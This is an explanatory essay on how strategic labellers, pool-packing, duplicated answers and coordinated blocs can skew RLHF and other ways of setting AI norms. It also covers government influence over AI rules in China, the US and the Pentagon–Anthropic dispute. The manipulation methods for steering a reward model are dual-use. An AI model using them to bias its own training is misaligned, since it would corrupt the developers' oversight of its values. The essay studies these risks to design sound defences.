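Refusing wins with 7 points, against 6 for summarising. But Ana prefers summarising to refusing, and if she claims that summarising is her first choice and refusing her last, summarising wins by 7 points to 6.

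### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Switching to another voting rule would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that members can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule that meets four conditions:

- it turns rankings into a single winner without using chance;
- members may hold any ranking of the options;
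- at least three options can win;
- no member is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

The case of two members shows why. Under a strategyproof rule, Ana's report leaves Ben a menu of results that he can bring about, and the rule must give him his favourite from that menu, or he would misreport. Ana's own favourite, *x*, is always on it, because Ben could simply agree with her. Suppose the menu also contains *y* but not *z*. If Ana ranks *z* above *y*, and Ben ranks *z* first and *y* second, *y* wins. Ana could then do better by naming *z* as her favourite, since both would be asking for *z* and it would win. To prevent this, the menu must contain either *x* alone, which makes Ana a dictator, or every option, which makes Ben one. (A further step rules out a menu that switches between the two.)

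The theorem implies only that opportunities to manipulate will sometimes arise, and members who don't know how the others will vote may miss them. But Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a convenor often can't guarantee that members won't know this.

### Opinions on a single scale

The theorem does not apply when the options lie on one scale and opinions are single-peaked, meaning that each member has an ideal setting and likes the result less the further it moves from that setting in either direction. This rules out some rankings. For example, someone whose ideal is 2 can't prefer 8 to 5.

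Suppose five members are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, and their ideal settings are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean is 5.6 and the median (the middle value) is 6. If the member who wants 2 reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 5.2, which she prefers, but the median stays at 6. She could move the median only by reporting a number above 6, and that would push it further from 2. The same reasoning applies to every other member, so the median is strategyproof, meaning that no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ideal setting.

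The median does not protect the panel from whoever appoints its members. If an appointer replaces the members whose ideals are 6 and 7 with two people who want 0, the ideals become 0, 0, 2, 5 and 8, and the median falls from 6 to 2 even though everyone reports honestly. The mean would have fallen less, from 5.6 to 3. A rule that stops members from lying can therefore be more vulnerable to packing.

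Many questions about AI do not fit on one scale. Some people would most like a chatbot to give an opinion on abortion, but would rather it refused to discuss the subject than summarised both sides. With two scales, taking the median of each is strategyproof only if each member's ideal position on one scale doesn't depend on the outcome on the other. This condition fails for someone who accepts frank medical advice only when it comes with warnings. For one standard class of preferences, if there is even a tiny dependence of this kind, dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes.

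### How training combines opinions

A developer that uses RLHF does not announce a voting rule, but the training applies one anyway. Labellers, the people who judge the model's answers, typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

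1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If answer A scores 0.4 higher than another answer, it wins about 60% of comparisons between them, and if it scores 3 higher, it wins about 95%. Further training makes the AI model produce high-scoring answers more often.

When labellers disagree, each answer still gets only one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, training ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's place depends on the average share of labellers who prefer it to another answer drawn at random. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It can also give labellers the same incentive as Ana to misreport their preferences, according to a proof cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

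Small distortions in the scores can have large effects on the model. In an idealised version of the last stage, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. Scoring 0.1 higher than a rival answer then raises an answer's odds against that rival by about 11% if *β* is 1, but multiplies them by about 20 if *β* is 30.

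Real reward models must also score answers that no labeller has seen, so judgements about one pair of answers affect the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can therefore rank one answer below another even when every labeller preferred the first.

### How far can one labeller move the model?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want to steer the final model. Each of *k* labellers judges *n* fixed pairs of answers. Answers have measurable features, such as detail or warnings, and each labeller values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The goal is to train the model that labellers value most on average, and the labellers are assumed to represent the public. Any labeller may judge the pairs using weights other than their own.

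Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for handling diverse preferences reward labellers for misreporting what they want. One method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, then chooses the answers with the highest total value across labellers. Suppose one labeller cares only about detail and another only about warnings. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warnings. If both labellers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warnings as much as she likes detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her own value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

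The damage can be far worse. In a simplified version of another of their examples, 100 honest labellers each get almost 1 point of value from answer A and none from B. One more labeller gets 0.01 points from B and none from A. If he can get the method to count B as worth 100 points to him, B wins, and the total value drops from almost 100 to 0.01. This lie works only because the method accepts a claim about 100 times as strong as anyone else's. If the method ignored anything above 2 points, the lie would fail.

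Removing every incentive to lie can also make the results worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible value, where *k* is the number of labellers. The limit is 10% with 10 labellers and 1% with 100. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance.

The loss comes from giving up compromises. Suppose ten labellers have ten different favourite answers, each worth 1 to its supporter and nothing to anyone else. All ten share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but a rule that picks one labeller's favourite, even a labeller chosen at random, yields only 1. Most groups will have less extreme preferences, so they may lose much less.

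### Using the median labeller

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that makes lying nearly useless instead of completely useless. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their choices, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

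If the estimates were perfect, nobody could gain by lying. When they come from *n* judged pairs, the most a labeller can gain is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, so judging four times as many pairs halves the limit. The pairs must cover every kind of behaviour the model might learn, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

Compared with the best possible model, the average value falls short by at most about

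√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

leaving out constants and some smaller factors. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but increases the second. If a developer went from 100 labellers to 1,000, each would have to judge 100 times as many pairs to keep the second term the same.

These guarantees assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding warnings without losing detail. The best model then has each feature at its maximum or minimum, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Real features often conflict. For example, a chatbot can't give more detail in a shorter answer.

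The limit on lost value also relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. The proof assumes this happens whenever extreme opinions are rare, but opinions must also be spread fairly evenly on both sides. Suppose 60% of labellers mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% badly want it, with a weight of 10. The average is 3.4 however many labellers there are, but the median is −1. The method would therefore remove a feature that a large minority values highly.

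### When labellers can only choose a side

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's judgements without estimating each person's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this can make RLHF strategyproof. They too assume that people value answers by a weighted sum of features. In their setting, the model chooses between two answers to each question, and the mix of questions is the same in training as in real use.

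Under these assumptions, the trained model is worth as much to each person, on average, as a procedure that picks a random labeller for each question and follows that person's choice. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, they control only which answer they pick. Training then approaches a separate vote on every question. Labellers do best by voting honestly, because voting against their own preference would make the result on that question worse for them without helping them on any other.

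This changes if choices also show how strongly people feel. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference for A might choose it only 60% of the time. By choosing it every time, they would add a full vote for A instead of 0.6 of one. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that exaggerating always benefits the labeller in this case, and that exaggerating more benefits them more. But with 100 equally weighted labellers, this one would raise A's share of the vote by only 0.4 percentage points.

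The two papers are compatible because they let labellers influence the result in different ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues let labellers misreport both the direction and the strength of their preferences. The method in their worst example adds up those strengths, so one labeller who exaggerates enough can outweigh many honest ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues get a strategyproof result only when strength has no effect. They also limit each question to two answers, which avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. This is a considerable simplification, since a real chatbot has countless possible answers.

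In both papers, ignoring how strongly people hold their opinions loses value. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that following random labellers can lose almost all of the possible value in the worst case. They also used four sets of real choices to measure how much value is lost compared with the model that would have the highest total value.

| What people chose between | Average split of opinion | Value lost |
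|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Places to send donated food | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| People to save in a trolley problem | 70–30 | 41.8% |

The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. The 1/*k* limit would allow a loss of more than 99.9% in a group that size, so the 26% loss is small by comparison, though still substantial. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. These figures measure the loss from preventing lies, not how often real labellers lie.

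Packing the pool of voters can sway a vote on each question as easily as it can sway the median. If one contractor's staff supply half the labels, they have half the votes, even if they are all honest. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that in RLHF, who enters the labelling pool already determines how much weight people's opinions get.

### Duplicated answers

A convenor can also change the result by listing nearly the same option twice. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices.

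Conitzer and colleagues warn that chatbots may often generate nearly identical answers, which the Borda count handles badly. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a summary to a refusal, 52% prefer a summary to an opinion, and 65% prefer a refusal to an opinion. The developer then adds a reworded copy of the opinion, and labellers split evenly between the two versions. The table shows the average share of labellers who prefer each answer to the others, before and after this change.

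| Answer | Three answers | With the copy added |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Refusal | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Opinion | 41.5% | 44.3% (each copy) |

The refusal now wins because it does especially well against opinions, and there are more of them. Yet no labeller has lied or changed their mind, and most still prefer the summary to each alternative. Whoever generates the answers, usually the developer, can therefore change the result, even by accident.

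Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when other answers are similar to it. If the two copies share the weight of one answer, the summary leads again with 56%. But someone has to decide how to measure similarity, for instance whether a polite refusal and a blunt one count as the same answer.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains on head-to-head comparisons without turning them into scores. In this example, it would choose the summary whether or not the options included an exact copy of the opinion, because the summary beats every other option. Near-copies can still affect its choices in other cases.

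### Blocs that coordinate

A strategyproof rule guarantees only that no member can gain by lying on their own. On a single scale, taking the median also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. If five members' ideal positions are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the median is 6, and the members at 2 and 5 can't lower it by themselves. They would need help from someone at 6 or above, who would be worse off unless a lobby paid them.

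Separate votes on several questions are more vulnerable, because groups can trade support. Suppose three equally large groups vote on two rules for a chatbot, with these gains and losses if each rule passes:

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | +5 | −1 | −5 |
| Rule 2 | −1 | +5 | −5 |

If everyone votes honestly, each rule fails, two groups to one. If X and Y agree to support both rules, both pass. X and Y each gain 4, while Z loses 10. Neither X nor Y could have gained by being the only one to lie.

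Each partner in a vote trade would do even better by accepting the other's votes and breaking its own promise. Keeping individual votes secret therefore makes these trades harder to enforce, because neither partner can check how the other voted. Secrecy wouldn't help against an employer who tells staff how to label and can check their work.

One person with several accounts can act as a bloc too. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under more than one name. The median is not false-name-proof. If the member who wants 2 adds two fake participants who also ask for 2, there are seven reports and the median falls from 6 to 5.

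Paying labellers for honesty may not stop blocs from manipulating the result. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) criticises existing payment schemes for considering only one worker's feedback and so ignoring conflicts among several strategic workers. Payments are also often impractical, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided them.

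### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

A convenor can make a bloc's size matter less by requiring support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, does this by favouring notes that are found helpful by people who have rated past notes differently. Polis, the platform Anthropic used for its public constitution, sorts participants into groups by how they vote. It can then rank statements by multiplying the shares of each group that agree.

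Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100. A statement with 90% support in the large group and 10% in the small one has 82% support overall, but its score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher.

If a statement needs support from more than half of each group to pass, the supporters of the 82% statement would have to get 81 recruits into the small group. Polis would place the recruits there only if they voted like that group on other statements.

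Requiring agreement across groups, like requiring a two-thirds majority, makes a statement much easier to block. Twenty recruits in the small group could stop the statement that has 60% support in both groups, while under a simple majority of all participants it would take 200. Cross-group agreement therefore suits a developer that would rather have no rule. Much also depends on which divisions the groups reflect, as with a balanced panel.

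Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a related safeguard on the chatbot data by looking for the model with the highest total value that kept every person above a minimum. Without the minimum, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen its answers at random. With it, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average value dropped, and dropped further as the minimum rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people. The same method can set a minimum for each group. But it gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so a person or group might gain by exaggerating how much an answer harms them.

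Rules of this kind need more information than anonymous judgements provide. If each person compares only one pair of answers, an indifferent public looks the same as one split between two fiercely opposed camps, because both produce a 50–50 result. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions about people's preferences. The developer would have to record which judgements came from the same person.

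## When does government control of AI norms count as capture?

A lobby that wants to change a norm-setting body's decisions has to win votes, supply evidence or get its allies appointed. A government can often give an order, and may be entitled to do so. People elect governments partly to make rules, so a minister who overrules an expert panel on how chatbots should treat children may be acting on the public's behalf. If every such order counted as capture, a body could avoid capture only by answering to no one.

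But people in government have interests of their own. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus seek larger budgets, and most politicians want to be re-elected and to face less criticism. Laffont and Tirole's model left these interests out because it assumed that Congress serves the public. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single central regulator would be a poor choice for advanced AI, partly for reasons of political economy. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Officials who wanted to impose their own norms would have to control several bodies instead of one. But officials would still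 decide which bodies to authorise, and could favour those that shared their views.

### Five tests for state capture

If Carpenter and Moss's definition is extended to the state, office-holders capture a body when they repeatedly and deliberately turn its decisions from the public interest towards their own. Five questions help to identify such cases:

- Did the government follow the law, including any duty to consult?
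- Did it publish reasons that outsiders could check?
- Can voters, courts or a later government reverse the change?
- Does the change affect only the AI that the state buys for itself, or everyone's?
- Do citizens benefit, or mainly the people in office?

The question of who benefits matters most because it is part of the definition. The other questions show how easily office-holders could serve themselves without anyone stopping them. Suppose a tax office requires its own chatbot to answer in plain language. Taxpayers benefit, and the rule affects no other chatbot. Now suppose a government gets a standards committee to require every chatbot in the country to refuse questions about ministers' expenses. Even if the government followed every legal step and published its reasons, the rule would mainly protect ministers. A breach of procedure doesn't prove capture, since a minister might skip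 a consultation to get a dangerous product off the market quickly.

It also matters whether the body was supposed to be independent. If a government gets a rule from a panel it controls instead of issuing it in its own name, people may mistake the government's wishes for expert advice and not know whom to blame.

### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 values that includes democracy, equality, patriotism and friendship. In early 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that put this requirement into a form providers could test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The group on core socialist values includes inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging the country's image,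 along with terrorism, pornography and false information. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

Providers can assess their own service or hire someone else to do it. The document sets these thresholds:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
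| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The limit on refusals prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions a model should answer must cover topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these in an acceptable way. A service that could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register with the authorities. In 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials were themselves testing companies' models. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

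The Chinese government followed a published procedure when it consulted on the measures, and it made concessions that helped industry. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems that are not offered to the public in mainland China.

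The measures do worse on the other tests. They apply to privately run services across mainland China, whether or not the state uses them. The government does not publish detailed results of the assessments, and voters cannot replace the leadership that set the rules. The protections for privacy and against discrimination benefit citizens, but a ban on damaging the country's image benefits office-holders, because officials decide what counts as damage and might include a true answer about a policy failure.

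Even so, the political rules may be better described as direct control that serves office-holders than as capture. TC260 works under the state and does not claim to be independent of it, so the government had no need to take it over. If a government secretly got an independent panel to adopt the same rules, that would be strong evidence of capture.

### The American order on "woke AI"

Two weeks before Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, President Trump signed an order on the government's own purchases of AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites,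 as one reason, a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma to avoid but gives no example from the political right.

The budget director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to get at least four things from a vendor:

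- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, system or data, such as a model card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Agencies can ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and the results of tests for political bias, but where practicable they should not demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. They must be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". The order still contains those words, so an agency could rely on them.

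In practice, the government mostly changed what vendors must disclose and promise. Large developers already published much of the required material. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for including the principles in its new solicitations and orders.

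The order does fairly well on most of the tests. The government published its reasons, a later president can revoke the order, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI works in the private market. But Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that when Trump signed it, he urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". A developer could respond by giving federal customers a version with different instructions. If maintaining two versions cost too much, the developer might change the model for everybody, and a purchasing rule would affect people who never use a government chatbot.

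The public may benefit from AI that is accurate about history and doesn't favour a party. The risk is that the people who enforce the rule, and so decide what is neutral, belong to one side of the disputes it covers. On the evidence so far, this is influence rather than capture. The case for capture would be much stronger if agencies repeatedly dropped models that produced criticism of the president but kept models that produced equally partisan praise of him.

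### The instruction to revise the NIST framework

On the same day as the order, the White House published an AI Action Plan that also affected guidance for private companies. In it, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI.

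NIST had written the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, and the feedback it received is public, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The instruction decided part of the new text before any similar process had taken place. In terms of the seven steps, the White House had taken over the choice of question and some of the answer.

The posted text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) changed much less than the announcement suggested. In July 2026, a year after the instruction to revise it, the section on the workforce still listed diversity, equity and inclusion as priorities for organisations. In August, a notice posted with the framework still described the revision as in progress. Companies may have acted on the announcement anyway.

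An elected government is entitled to direct its own agency, and a later one could restore the deleted words. But NIST's framework is meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI, so the revision would affect much more than federal purchases. Removing "misinformation" could change what companies measure. Suppose a developer uses the framework as a checklist and tests its chatbot for false claims about elections only because misinformation is on the list. If NIST deletes the item, the developer may drop the test, and voters will know less about the chatbot, whichever party its errors help. To revise the framework fairly, NIST would publish the evidence for each deletion and let the original contributors respond.

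### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic concerned a developer's own rules. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

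In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 6 March, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also apply to defence contractors' Pentagon work.

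Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Found one designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other by two votes to one |

The San Francisco and Washington rulings can both stand for now because they concern different legal grounds, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the San Francisco judge found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

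On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

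The Pentagon has a reasonable claim to decide how it fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons, but they cannot remove Anthropic's managers. A military that depends on a model also has reason to worry if its supplier can restrict the model's use. These arguments would justify buying from another supplier, but they are a weaker defence of stopping other companies from using Claude on Pentagon work, especially if officials did so to punish Anthropic for its public position.

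This case fits the definition of capture poorly, whichever court was right. Hegseth did not take over a panel or change Anthropic's policy, and the evidence concerns one dispute. The greater danger is to norms that other developers have yet to write. If a developer earns $500 million a year from defence contractors and thinks a ban on mass surveillance carries a 10% risk of losing that income, the ban's expected cost is $50 million a year. The developer might leave it out without any official asking. If several developers did so, the government would have changed the industry's norms well beyond its own purchases. Researchers could test this by comparing developers' usage policies before and after March 2026 and checking whether those with more defence income removed more limits.

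### Replacing a whole panel

The clearest recent example of a government taking over an expert body comes from health policy, so it is only an analogy for AI. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get. Its recommendations can affect what insurers must cover once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts them. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members. He named the first replacements two days later.

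Kennedy justified the removal by accusing the old committee of conflicts of interest, presenting his takeover as a cure for capture. The evidence for his charge was weak. Research led by Genevieve Kanter found that about 5% of the committee's members reported a conflict in 2024, down from 43% in 2000. A few conflicts could still have been a reason to remove the members concerned or bar them from some votes.

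The new committee changed policy quickly. It voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, stopped recommending COVID vaccines as routine, and in December voted eight to three to leave the hepatitis B vaccine for most newborns to individual choice. The CDC adopted these recommendations. In January 2026, the government bypassed even the new committee and cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

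The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued, relying partly on the balance requirement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which scientists had also used against the EPA's grant rule. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that at most six of the committee's 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines, counting two recent appointees whose qualifications he had assumed (Murphy 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Choosing members had historically taken about two years, but this time it had apparently taken less than four months, without the usual public notice or vetting.

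Murphy concluded that Kennedy had probably broken the balance requirement. The committee's charter made this easier to show because it required expertise in vaccines or immunisation. The government replied that the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields but held that a committee of people without the relevant expertise could not represent the range of expert opinion. He also found that the government had given no reason for ignoring the committee's rules. He blocked 13 appointees and suspended the committee's votes and the January cuts.

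These findings were preliminary, and the government appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed that remedy (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By then the committee now had too few members to vote, so it had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the March order.

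The balance requirement worked, but late and only in part. Kennedy's committee, whose legality was doubtful, operated for nine months before a court stopped it. The order did not reinstate the members he had removed, so the country was left without a working panel, which may suit a government that dislikes expert advice.

The protection is also fragile. Murphy noted that in December 2025 the government repealed the regulation requiring advisory committees to have a written plan for balanced membership. The vaccine committee still had its old plan, which helped the judge see what balance should look like, but a new AI committee might have none. The district court also asked both sides whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had taken the vaccine committee outside the act, according to the *Defendants’ Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). The medical groups answered that the committee was still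 mainly advisory, because its recommendations had no effect on coverage until the CDC's director adopted them. If that is what keeps a committee under the act, an AI panel could lose the protection by gaining the power to make binding decisions, which would also make it worth capturing.

Kennedy's takeover does badly on most of the five tests. A judge found that he had probably broken the law and had not explained himself, and the recommendations affected patients and doctors across the country. The takeover can be reversed, but only slowly. It is harder to say whether he acted for his own benefit, because he may sincerely believe that his policies protect children. But if sincerity were a full defence, any office-holder with strong opinions could keep replacing a panel's members until the panel agreed with him.

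An AI panel would in some ways be easier to replace than a vaccine panel. Vaccine experts could point to a charter, decades of practice and published trials, while a new panel on chatbot behaviour would have a short record and no agreement on who counts as an expert. Its charter should therefore specify the expertise it needs, stagger members' terms and allow removal only for stated reasons. A government could still change the charter, but it would have to do so openly.

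### Governments in international standards bodies

In international standards bodies, governments and companies influence AI norms through national delegations. A delegation that argues for its country's interests is doing its job, so capture would require one state, or a group of states, to control the whole committee.

The voting rules of ISO and IEC make it difficult for a single government to control their standards. Each country has one vote, and a draft standard needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it. If 30 participating countries vote and no others do, a government needs 23 votes to pass a draft and eight to block one, so it needs allies either way. A multinational company can put staff into several delegations without persuading any government, as Microsoft did with the European committee JTC 21.

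A delegate's nationality is a poor guide to whose interests they serve. When SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, first met in Beijing in 2018, the American standards institute ran its secretariat, but its chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei. A state agency oversees China's participation, while a private organisation that relies heavily on company experts represents the United States. This makes it easier for the Chinese government to instruct its delegation and for American companies to make their own position the national one.

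The best-known evidence of pressure to vote as a bloc comes from mobile phone standards, where companies vote directly. In 2016, the Chinese company Lenovo initially supported a technology backed by the American firm Qualcomm over one backed by Huawei. In 2018, Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of disloyalty, and its founder declared that Chinese companies should stand together. Lenovo said it had voted for Huawei's technology in a later round. The episode shows that companies can face strong patriotic pressure, much of it from the public, but it doesn't show that the government ordered anyone's vote.

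The evidence on AI standards is mostly counts of proposals and leadership positions. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were shaping facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so a surveillance company could gain a market by writing one. But a proposal is only an attempt at influence, and some Chinese local governments have paid companies for leading work on international standards, which encourages companies to submit more proposals, including weak ones.

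Counts of national positions can also understate American influence, because they miss American companies' employees in other countries' delegations. Suppose Chinese delegates submit 40 proposals and the committee adopts eight, while American delegates submit 15 and it adopts ten. China would lead in proposals submitted, but the United States would lead in proposals adopted. If a British delegate who works for an American company wrote five more of the adopted proposals, a count by nationality would credit them to Britain. A better study would record each author's employer, follow the text through every draft and assess whether the final wording served the public less well than the alternatives the committee rejected.

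The EU has tried to limit foreign influence by changing who votes. Companies can vote directly in ETSI, its telecommunications standards organisation. In 2022, the EU changed its law so that only national standards bodies could take certain key decisions there on standards the Commission had requested. Foreign companies that had voted directly lost power, but they could still put their employees on the national committees.

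## Do rotation and transparency prevent capture?

Changing who votes hinders an outside party only until it gets to know the new voters. A convenor can repeat the change by rotating members at fixed intervals, and can also let outsiders see what members do. Both remedies can weaken a lobby, but rotation gives power to whoever appoints the new members, and some kinds of transparency give a lobby the information it wants.

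### A bribery game with changing partners

A lobby and a panel member can't enforce a secret deal in court, so each has to trust the other. Trust comes more easily if they will meet again, because the lobby can make next year's favour depend on this year's vote. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested whether rotation undermines this trust, after the German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts. He had some reason to doubt that it would, because bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities even though a city and the people who vote on its bid rarely deal with each other again.

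His participants, mostly students in Bonn, played 30 rounds in pairs, one as a firm and the other as an official. In each round the firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, a play currency that the players later exchanged for cash. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and an accepted bribe tripled in value when it reached the official. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid both players 36 talers, and one that favoured the firm. The second option paid the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. If the official accepted a bribe of 6 talers and favoured the firm, both players ended the round with 48, and the other participants lost 48 in total. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

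| | Same partner throughout | New random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Decisions that harmed the others | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Harmful decisions fell by more than bribes did, partly because officials with changing partners were less likely to return a favour.

Later experiments agree about officials but not about firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours when their partners changed. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

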